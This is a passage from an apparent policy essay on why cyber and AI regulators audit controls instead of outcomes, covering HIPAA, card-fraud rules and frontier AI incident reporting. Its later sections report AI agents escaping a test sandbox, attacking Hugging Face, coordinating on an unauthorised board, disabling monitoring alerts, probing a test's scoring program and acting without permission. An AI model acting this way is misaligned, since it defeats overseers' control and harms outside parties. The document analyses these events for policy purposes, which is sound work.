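The cheapest choice is to write the plan and ignore it. To change that, the regulator would have to catch more than 20 percent of companies that ignore their plans. It would also have to raise the expected penalty for having no plan above $220,000, or the company would skip the plan. Even then, the company could leave the expensive measure out. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies have little reason to list a hazard that an inspector is unlikely to find, especially if it would be costly to fix.

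Planning works better when the measures a company identifies also benefit the company. Massachusetts required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. A pipeline operator also loses money when an attack shuts it down, so it has some reason to fix the gaps it finds, though less than the public would like.

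Inspectors with enough time and expertise can judge whether a plan is adequate, not just whether it exists. When the USDA reviewed 47 meat plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42, but those reviews covered slightly less than 1 percent of plants. TSA has to approve plans for only about 100 critical facilities, so it is better placed to examine each one closely. Whether it does so depends on its staff, and DWT notes that the 2022 directive gave TSA no deadline for completing its reviews.

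Despite these weaknesses, the food rules may have worked. After they took effect, the share of the USDA's meat samples that contained Salmonella fell by 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that other changes could have contributed. The USDA could measure the fall because it had taken samples before and after the rules. The FDA hadn't done the same for seafood, so it could report only that sanitary practices had improved.

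An outcome measure can therefore help a regulator evaluate its rules across a whole industry even when using it against a single plant would be unfair. Dempsey wants something similar for cybersecurity and supports a proposed Bureau of Cyber Statistics, which would match reports of attacks and near misses with information about each victim's defences to learn which controls reduce risk.

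## Was missing data the cause, or would regulators have written control lists anyway?

If missing data led cyber regulators to audit controls, we would expect them to have complained about the lack of data when they wrote their rules, and to have cut back their control lists wherever someone later counted the losses. We can roughly check both predictions against the history of the main rules.

### Five sets of controls in twenty years

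Official checks on company computers go back to at least 1970. In that year, according to Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, formalised its examinations of banks' data processing. Its aim was to prevent computer fraud and embezzlement, and its examiners looked at internal controls and physical security. Five later documents show how the approach spread:

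| Year | Document | Who wrote it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book | US Department of Defense | Security features in computer products, with grades from D up to A1 |
| 1995 | BS 7799 | British Standards Institution | Good security practice for organisations of any kind |
| 2002 | Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) | US Congress | A risk-based security programme at every federal agency, with a yearly independent evaluation |
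| 2003 | HIPAA Security Rule, under a 1996 health insurance law | US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Safeguards for electronic health records |
| 2004 | Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) | Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks | Twelve groups of requirements for businesses that handle card data |

None of them sets a limit on losses.

The Defense Department wrote the Orange Book to tell manufacturers what to build and to help officials choose secure products. Buyers have to judge a new product before it has any record of losses. The military had also tried testing security directly in the 1970s by having its own teams attack systems. They got into almost every system they tried, and repairing the flaws they found gave no assurance about the flaws they had missed. So the department did lack a usable measure of results, but this had little to do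 with unreported breaches. The difficulty was closer to Herley's point that nobody can observe that a system is secure.

BS 7799, by contrast, grew out of a 1993 British government code of practice. Shell, BT, Marks & Spencer and other large companies helped compile it from what well-run companies were already doing. An international version followed in 2000, and its descendants, the ISO 27000 series, are still widely used.

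FISMA is a useful test because the American government was regulating itself. It could order its own agencies to report every incident, and the law required them to report incidents to a central office. After twenty years of compulsory reporting, the government had a count of incidents but often no explanation of them. In fiscal year 2022 the largest category of reported incidents was "Other/Unknown", according to GAO's *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024). That category is for attacks that fit no other heading or whose cause nobody has identified.

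### What the authors of the health rule said

American agencies have to publish their reasons for a new rule, so the HIPAA Security Rule came with a long explanation. In its August 1998 proposal, HHS (1998) observed that the country had no national security standard, so each health care provider and insurer had to define its own requirements. The proposal's *Impact Analysis* described security as "an on-going, dynamic process" rather than a product. According to Route Fifty's *HCFA develops draft standards for protecting privacy of medical data* (1998), officials also said that the law didn't mandate a particular technology because institutions have different security requirements.

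The proposal would still have imposed 69 features on every organisation, from a national insurer to a rural clinic. After public comments, HHS restructured the rule to make it easier on small organisations, according to the final *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. HHS made many features "addressable", so a clinic could write down why one didn't suit it and use a reasonable equivalent. HHS noted that many commenters also wanted a technology-neutral rule so that they could choose their own products and adopt new ones later. The final version appeared in the Federal Register's *Health Insurance Reform Security Standards* (2003), and most organisations had until April 2005 to comply.

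These reasons concern cost, changing technology and differences between organisations, not missing data on harm. But they are weak evidence against the scarcity explanation, because Congress had already chosen to require safeguards. The 1996 law required everyone who held health information to maintain "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards". HHS could decide which safeguards to require, but a limit on stolen records would have been a different kind of rule from the one Congress had asked for.

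The Privacy Act of 1974 told federal agencies to protect personal records with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The 1999 law behind the FTC's Safeguards Rule uses the same words, which Congress seems to have taken from its own earlier work. Reusing a phrase from one law to the next for 25 years looks more like habit than a fresh judgement each time that harm was impossible to measure.

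HHS later obtained some of the data it had lacked. Since 2009 health organisations have had to report breaches of unsecured health information, and HHS publishes a list of those affecting 500 people or more. In January 2025 it proposed to remove most of the flexibility it had granted in 2003 and to make encryption and multi-factor authentication compulsory, with limited exceptions, partly because large breaches on that list had risen steeply. This counts against the strong form of the scarcity explanation, in which better data brings regulators back to outcomes, because after fifteen years of breach reports HHS proposed stricter controls rather than an outcome target. A defender of the explanation could fairly reply that the reports count the people whose records were exposed but don't measure how much those people suffered.

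### An official admission, about a strategy

The clearest official statement of the scarcity explanation comes from a 2024 exchange between GAO and the Office of the National Cyber Director about the National Cybersecurity Strategy. The office intended to measure the strategy's overall performance by the percentage of its 69 planned initiatives that federal agencies completed on time. GAO objected that this wouldn't show whether the initiatives had achieved anything. The office's staff replied that outcome measures "do not currently exist" in the field, and in written comments the office called developing them an open research problem.

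GAO disagreed and gave examples. Officials could count the alerts they produced from companies' incident reports (not the reports themselves, which Scott's account mentions) and ask recipients whether the alerts had improved their security. They could count operations against criminal groups and measure how quickly agencies organised them. They could also use the Treasury's ransomware figures, which put the value of incidents reported for 2021 at about $886 million.

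The office answered that these were measures of output, meaning the work an agency does rather than its effect. That is true of the alerts and the operations, but not of the Treasury figure, which is a sum of money connected with actual crimes. The figure's weakness is that it covers only reported incidents. The office could reasonably have said that it had no outcome measure it trusted, but it went too far in claiming that none existed.

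The exchange is also limited as historical evidence because the office was explaining why it wouldn't grade the government's own strategy by results, rather than choosing between a loss limit and a control list in a rule for private companies. Any organisation explaining why its own side's plan shouldn't be graded that way has some interest in finding that results can't be measured.

The office accepted GAO's recommendation to develop outcome measures where initiatives lend themselves to them. In August 2025 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and the office expected to complete the work with the 2026 update of its implementation plan. The White House replaced the strategy on 6 March 2026, apparently without the action plan that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had promised would accompany the new one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's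 Cyber Strategy* (2026). In November the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross, as DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026).

In its new strategy, the administration objects to cyber defence becoming a "costly checklist", a phrase quoted by The Record. Cairncross also said two regulations needed attention, the SEC's disclosure rule and CIRCIA, both of which require companies to report incidents. So although the administration dislikes checklists, it may narrow the reporting duties that could provide an alternative to them.

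### Five rival explanations

Regulators might have had other reasons for writing control lists. Most of these are compatible with missing data, and several probably operated together. We can still tell them apart, because each leads us to expect something that missing data alone does not.

| Rival explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Firms differ too much for one standard | Regulators let firms choose their own controls, and loosen uniform lists when firms point out their differences |
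| Regulators inherited an audit tradition | Control checks come before any search for outcome data, and continue after the data arrive |
| Industry influenced the drafting | Rules resemble what large firms already do, and costly requirements disappear after complaints |
| Firms and courts want legal certainty | Lists become more specific after complaints about vagueness, even if the data haven't changed |
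| Harm is too late a moment to intervene | Regulators require controls even where they can count every loss, especially if nobody can undo the harm |

HHS's treatment of small clinics fits the view that **firms differ**. David Thaw argues more generally in The Regulatory Review that threats vary between organisations and that each organisation knows its own threats best. But variety can't explain the absence of outcome limits, since Coglianese and Lazer's scheme recommends such limits for varied firms whose results are easy to measure. The variety explanation complements the scarcity explanation more than it competes with it.

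The bank examinations of 1970 are good evidence for an **inherited audit tradition**. The examiners inspected controls, as auditors already did with paper ledgers, even though embezzled money is much easier to count than copied data because a bank's books eventually fail to balance.

In a more recent case, the FTC ordered Twitter in 2011 to improve its security and have an outside assessor review it every two years. In 2020 hackers took over prominent accounts in what one security expert called the worst breach ever of a major social media platform. Dempsey (2023) reports in *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* that the assessment covering that period nevertheless concluded that Twitter's controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance. The breach had been in the news around the world, so nobody lacked information about the outcome. A former security chief at Twitter later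 alleged that more than half of its 8,000 staff still had privileged access in 2021, a flaw the FTC had complained about in 2010.

Regulators have also required controls without checking them, which is a problem for the scarcity explanation. Its central claim is that an inspector can verify a control more easily than an outcome. But in 2016 the US Defense Department began to let contractors certify their own compliance with a long list of controls. When its inspector general examined ten contractors for a 2019 report, seven weren't enforcing multi-factor authentication and six weren't fixing known flaws promptly. If the department had chosen the list mainly because controls are easy to inspect, it would presumably have inspected sooner. Dempsey reports that it has since planned outside assessments for many contractors and government assessments for the most sensitive work.

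Industry helped to shape these rules. Large companies helped to write the code behind BS 7799. Thaw explains that both the health and the financial security laws required regulators to consult before they wrote their rules. Security chiefs he interviewed thought their participation had brought the rules closer to the public interest, though they were likely to favour a process they had taken part in. Regulators dropped the pipeline deadlines, and HHS retreated from 69 compulsory features, after complaints from the organisations that would have had to comply.

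Industry has also shaped, or at least benefited from, the limits on how regulators may use outcome data. Dempsey notes that under CIRCIA the government may not use companies' incident reports to regulate them. CISA could still publish totals for a sector, but a regulator holding a pipeline operator to a loss limit would need data from somewhere else. So even perfect CIRCIA reports wouldn't bring American regulators back to regulating outcomes unless Congress changed the law.

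Industry groups now cite the lack of evidence as an argument against the rules. The Internet Security Alliance's *A Zero Cost Path to American Cybersecurity* (2025), a lobbying paper, asserts that no study has ever shown that cyber regulations improve security. The Alliance wants the White House to make agencies change or remove any cyber rule that they can't show is worth its cost. Thaw's breach data are an attempt at such a study, though a weak one. The proposal would judge regulations by measured results without holding companies to any. The paper's case for urgency depends on attacks costing trillions of dollars a year, but a few pages later it complains that nobody has an economic model of cyber risk.

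Industry influence explains why some rules are loose, but it explains less well why they take the form of controls. An industry that wanted weak rules could just as well have lobbied for a lenient limit on losses.

The wish for legal certainty explains why regulators wrote lists of specific controls. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable security programme. The court found the order too vague to enforce because it didn't specify what the company had to do or stop doing. The FTC then wrote more detailed orders and cited the ruling as one reason. Data on the frequency and cost of breaches had not improved in the meantime.

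Companies want certainty for much the same reason as courts. The Pentagon used to require contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner", and Healey notes that a firm could take a month to fix a flaw and then learn that the Pentagon had expected it within a week. Investigations after a breach give other companies little guidance, because they nearly always end in a settlement without any admission of wrongdoing and tend to focus on the one mistake that the attackers exploited. Ohio went further in 2018 with a law that gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if it was following a recognised list of controls, such as the ISO 27000 series.

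A list of controls gives a company more certainty than a numerical limit on losses, even though both can be equally precise, because the company can choose to follow the list. It can decide whether to encrypt its laptops, but not whether a foreign intelligence service will attack it, so staying under a loss limit depends partly on luck. Luck matters more when serious breaches are rare, so the desire for certainty and the statistical problem reinforce each other.

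The remaining rival explanation is that **evidence of outcomes comes too late**. Dempsey compares cyber rules with fire codes that specify how a building should perform. Inspectors can't observe that performance until the building catches fire, which is too late to help the people inside. He also cites a 2007 warning from two British commentators that outcome-based rules may produce bursts of excessive enforcement after an incident that attracts political attention.

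If this is right, a regulator with perfect loss data would still require controls against harm that nobody can reverse. The health breaches are consistent with this, since a hospital can't make a stolen psychiatric record private again. We should also see regulators rely more on outcomes where victims can recover their losses, and the best place to check is payment fraud.

### When somebody does count the losses

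Payment fraud is easier to measure than other cyber harm. Victims usually notice missing money and tell the bank because they want it back. The bank knows the exact amount and how many payments it handled. Cases are also frequent. If one in every thousand payments is fraudulent, a bank that processes 10 million payments a year will see about 10,000 cases. If the cases are independent, chance will rarely move that total by more than 2 percent, so a real change in security should show up in it.

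Outcome rules exist here, as we would expect if scarce data were the cause. Visa and Mastercard both monitor fraud and disputed payments. Under its 2025 programme, Visa adds up reported frauds and disputes on payments made without the physical card and divides the total by the number of such payments. Acquirers, the banks that process payments for shops, face extra fees if this ratio exceeds a threshold set at a fraction of 1 percent.

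The same networks also impose PCI DSS, with its twelve groups of required controls. These controls address a different harm from the fraud ratio, so PCI DSS is not clear evidence that a regulator (here a private one) with outcome data would demand controls anyway. Suppose thieves copy a million card numbers from a hotel chain and use them at electronics shops. The fraud ratio rises at the shops, while the hotel's ratio stays the same. A limit on fraud ratios gives the hotel little reason to protect its database, so the card networks need something else to make it do so.

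Card networks can charge a breached merchant for the damage, since they can often trace stolen cards back to a common source. Under Visa's scheme, the merchant's bank compensates the banks that issued the stolen cards. But Visa's rules also have it look for a violation of PCI DSS, the industry's list of security controls, that could have let the thieves in. In 2013 the retailer Genesco sued Visa over more than $13 million in such charges, arguing that Visa had no proof of a violation. The networks still used the control list to decide who was at fault after they had calculated the harm, because they wanted legal certainty, not because they lacked data.

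European law has the best example of good data replacing a control. Since 2019, payment companies in the European Union have had to use multi-factor authentication for most online payments. A company may skip this step on card payments that look low-risk if its measured fraud rate is low enough. The limit is 0.13 percent of the value of payments for transactions of up to €100, and 0.01 percent for transactions of up to €500. The exemption depends on a measured outcome, and the company loses it if fraud rises. The strong form of the scarcity explanation predicts this result, which occurred in an area of cybersecurity where cases are numerous and banks can refund the victims.

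Britain uses outcomes differently, by making banks pay for fraud. In October 2024 its Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most customers tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The regulator had already begun publishing results for named banks in 2023, including the share of losses each refunded and the amount of fraud per million pounds of payments. The reimbursement rule sets no limit on fraud and lets banks choose their own defences.

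But the regulator also imposed a specific control. In 2019 it ordered the largest banking groups to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account, and it later extended the requirement to hundreds of other firms. It kept this requirement when it made banks pay for fraud. One reason is that a name check works only if the receiving bank answers the query, so no bank can adopt it alone. Some controls are worth requiring even with perfect loss data, because they depend on every firm doing the same thing.

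In all three payment systems, regulators or card networks added an outcome rule once they could count the losses. Only the European rule allows a firm to skip a control if its losses are low.

### The two-hour target

Recovery time is even easier to measure than fraud, and American financial regulators have had a target for it since 2003. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted Wall Street, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the regulator of national banks published a paper on how the financial system should recover from a large disaster. They set a goal of resuming within two hours for organisations that clear and settle trades in critical markets, and within four hours for other firms with an important role in those markets. The paper covered disruptions in general, not only cyberattacks. It described a capacity that firms should build, so an examiner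 could assess it from plans and tests without waiting for a disaster.

In October 2020 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators published a paper on operational resilience for the largest banks. Each bank was to set its own "tolerance for disruption", the amount of disruption it could accept given its risks and abilities, instead of meeting a common number.

Missing data can't explain this change, because outages hadn't become any harder to time. A company can even produce the data itself. Healey says Netflix deliberately takes parts of its own systems offline to make sure they recover, and suggests that a firm could prove its resilience to a regulator by showing that it had survived ten such outages that day.

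Differences between firms explain more. Clearing organisations still have the two-hour goal, and a 2014 Federal Reserve regulation applies it to the most important payment and clearing systems. There are only a few of these, and they all have to finish their work by the end of the day or other institutions can't settle their accounts. A large bank runs hundreds of services, and no single time limit would suit them all, because some can be down for two days without much harm and others for barely two minutes.

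Fast recovery is also less clearly desirable after a cyberattack than after a flood, because the bank may restore corrupted records or let the intruder back in. Under international guidance from 2016, clearing houses kept the goal of resuming operations within two hours but were warned not to resume if that would spread the damage. So even a regulator that can measure recovery time accurately has to decide how much downtime is acceptable, for which services, and when a longer outage would be safer. In 2020 American regulators left much of that decision to the banks.

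## What outcome data exist on AI failures?

Card networks can add up their fraud losses and banks can measure how long their outages last, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm that AI systems cause. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The severity of the dilemma depends on the same problems that troubled cyber regulators: unreported failures, uncertain causes and the rarity of the worst events.

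### What reaches the public

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies mostly on journalists. Anyone can submit a news story about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors decide whether to include it and group all coverage of the same event as one incident. The OECD uses software to find similar stories in news from around the world. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

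That increase could mean more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it. The databases help show what kinds of harm occur, such as faked videos and scams, but they miss anything no journalist hears about. They also don't measure exposure, because nobody records how often the same systems ran without trouble.

Some AI failures become public only months later. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs and visiting websites) took over a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, and the public found out in early September through Reuters, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI explained its decision by saying that the episode didn't amount to a security incident.

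On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six other incidents and promised to disclose more. Its new framework covers incidents that caused no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet without permission so it could cite the file in its answer. OpenAI warned that the six cases don't indicate how often its models misbehave. According to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered several of them on 25 May, nearly four months before it published them.

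OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward AI safety incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex incidents, which are the most likely to have harmed someone outside the company, can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A small local outlet reports that the suit puts the number of publicly disclosed incidents at 28 (Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*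 (2026)). If both figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents the company knew of.

This looks like the Hive case, in which the FBI found that only about one in five ransomware victims had gone to the police. But the FBI had a list of victims that didn't depend on their reports, while California's count comes from OpenAI and so leaves out anything OpenAI failed to notice. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

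The 80 cases are also hard to turn into a rate. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has yet tested the state's claims. The cases vary widely in size. One of OpenAI's September reports covers 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions, and another incident involved hundreds of agents. We also don't know the total exposure, such as how many hours the agents operated. Eighty losses of control would be one every 12,500 hours if agents ran for a million hours, but one every 1.25 million hours if they ran for a hundred million.

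Other developers' records contain even less information. Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The remaining companies haven't reported any such incidents, which may mean that they had none, didn't look for them, or decided not to mention them.

### What developers have to report

Three sets of rules require, or will soon require, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to report some incidents to a government.

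| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
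| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | With the other high-risk duties, now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |

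The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Another is death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model. A third is death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

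Only the remaining kind requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's government said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, the harm wasn't catastrophic, and the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

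The second reason seems weaker than the first. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. One could argue that agents which secretly escaped OpenAI's controls and attacked another company did meet the deception clause. That depends on whether they deceived OpenAI or merely evaded it, and on how much catastrophic risk had increased. The state evidently didn't read the clause that way. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

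New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm followed. The final text is much closer to California's.

Europe goes further, at least for companies that sign its voluntary code of practice. They have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including a model copying its own weights outside the developer's control. The code doesn't require an injury, so it comes closer to covering an event like the Hugging Face attack, though how it applies to an unreleased model is less clear. The reporting duty for high-risk systems will take effect later because the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

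Reporting deadlines help only after someone notices the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a similar Australian law could have made OpenAI report sooner after August, but it wouldn't have shortened the two months before OpenAI knew. The deadline in CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law, doesn't help with undetected incidents either.

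The public may not learn much from the reports California receives. Each report must give the date of the incident, a short plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require companies to say what the incident cost or which safeguard failed. According to the text published by CounselStack, a legal website, the reports are exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without company names. Even the versions sent to legislators may have trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025).

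There are no official figures yet. Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no count of reports received, and the state's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The European Commission doesn't appear to have published a count either. If California's summary shows no incidents, that will be hard to interpret, because a year with dozens of agent escapes could produce the same result.

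### Reading the agents' messages

Investigators have learned more about the cause of the Hugging Face attack than they usually learn about a breach by human hackers. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had deliberately turned off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route outside was a service that fetched software libraries. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to spread through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

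METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was able to study the agents' messages to each other and their reasoning. In August 2026 it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The messages changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. In a letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general also said the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Moving the answer key somewhere safer therefore wouldn't have removed their main reason to break out.

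Even the better evidence didn't identify a single cause. The attack depended on the flaw in the library service, and OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI blamed insufficient security controls and models that had advanced faster than it expected. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These explanations could all be true, just as more than one lapse at Microsoft led to the theft of State Department email. But a regulator can check most of them against a record of what the agents did.

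### Estimating what AI adds to misuse

Causes are much harder to establish when a person uses an AI system to do harm. Suppose a man with no scientific training poisons someone after asking a chatbot for advice over several months. Police might recover every conversation and still not know whether he could have carried out the poisoning using only a library and a search engine.

To decide whether a misuse case is reportable under California's law, a developer would have to estimate what would have happened without its model. A harm counts towards the law's catastrophic threshold only if the model "materially" contributed, and the law excludes risks from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

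The same difficulty affects harms that have already reached the courts. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that include its chatbot coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote to a person in distress, but it can't show what that person would have done without the chatbot.

Researchers can estimate the AI's contribution by randomly giving some people access to it, which avoids the confounding that spoils many comparisons of security controls. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only about half could also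 use AI models.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells in a dish, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

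The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group. By the formula for comparing two groups of firms, it would have needed about 320 in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

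The result was also becoming outdated by the time it appeared, because developers had released stronger models between the summer and February. They have released more since, but no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to exist. A new trial would take months, and developers would again be replacing the tested models by the time the results came out. It would also have to recruit experts to show whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills, who may be the more dangerous group.

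### Why a clean record ages quickly

No AI system is known to have caused the kind of catastrophe SB 53 was written to prevent. This is only weak evidence about the risk from any particular model. By the rule of three, observing no failures in n independent trials rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

If a hypothetical model handled a billion conversations a day for 100 days without causing a catastrophe, we could be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 3 in 100 billion per conversation. At a billion conversations a day, that limit still allows about 11 catastrophes a year. More conversations per day would lower the limit per conversation but not the annual limit, because the model would also have proportionally more conversations each year. If its developer replaced it after six months, the model's own clean record could not rule out a rate of nearly six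 catastrophes a year at the same confidence level.

Nobody thinks the rate is that high, since earlier models have had clean records too. But a clean record is reassuring about a similar successor only if the earlier model was capable of causing a disaster and had ample opportunity to do so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as even more capable, so the good behaviour of much weaker models in the same kind of sandbox would have been a poor guide to how these agents would behave.

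Cyber regulators face a milder version of this problem, because attackers and software also change. But many of the basic safeguards they ask about, such as fast patching, have stayed relevant for years. With AI, the system itself may have changed before the first annual summary of incidents is out.

Outcome data are scarcest for the most severe failures. Agents have escaped from their test environments or entered other people's systems often enough for regulators to begin studying those events, if companies report them consistently. Some of these events are precursors, which involve some of the steps that lead to a serious accident but stop short of one. Having enough precursors to study does not establish how well they predict a catastrophe.

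### Where AI regulators are better placed

An AI regulator has far fewer companies to watch than a cyber regulator. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only a handful of companies worldwide meet both thresholds, whereas CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations. A regulator could therefore ask every frontier developer for its incident count and send staff to check how the company compiled it.

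Comparing companies is harder when there are so few. If one developer reported 80 losses of control and another reported three, the first might have worse controls, run more agents or simply search harder for them. Six or seven companies are too few to adjust for all of these differences, or to test a safeguard by randomly assigning it to some of them. Many harms will also happen on the networks of customers who run agents themselves, and a regulator who watched only the developers would see few of them.

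Every company's network is different, but an AI developer can run thousands of exact copies of one model. If one copy has a dangerous flaw, so do the rest, and a repair can reach them all. The flaw can also cause failures in many places at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, so the clean records of a million copies aren't a million independent pieces of evidence that the model is safe.

Copies of the same model can also behave differently when they have different tasks or read different messages, so a regulator has to know about the circumstances as well as the model. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in the message board and about 700 went on to attack. More than one model was involved, which may partly explain why only some attacked.

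Researchers can put a model in those circumstances a thousand times, change one safeguard and count how often the result changes, which they can't do with a real breach. This avoids both confounding and small samples, provided the test resembles real use. Real users will give a model tools and instructions that no tester thought of, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testing dangerous abilities can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

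The detailed logs may be the biggest advantage, since human intruders rarely leave a record of their plans. But someone has to read the logs in time, and OpenAI took about two months to learn what its agent had done in Australia. The reasoning written in the logs may also be incomplete. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. Developers also have no logs from models that people download and run on their own computers.

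Developers also decide how much to record and who can see the records. Many lawyers already discourage written breach reports for fear of lawsuits. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents, so AI companies' lawyers may now see a similar reason to keep fewer records.

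## Are frontier AI laws being pulled toward checklists?

Incident reporting is a small part of the new AI laws. Most of their duties apply before anything goes wrong, and the main one is to write a safety plan and follow it. The bottle-cap rule limits how many children can open the package, but none of the AI laws sets a similar limit on how dangerous a model may be.

### Three states, nearly one text

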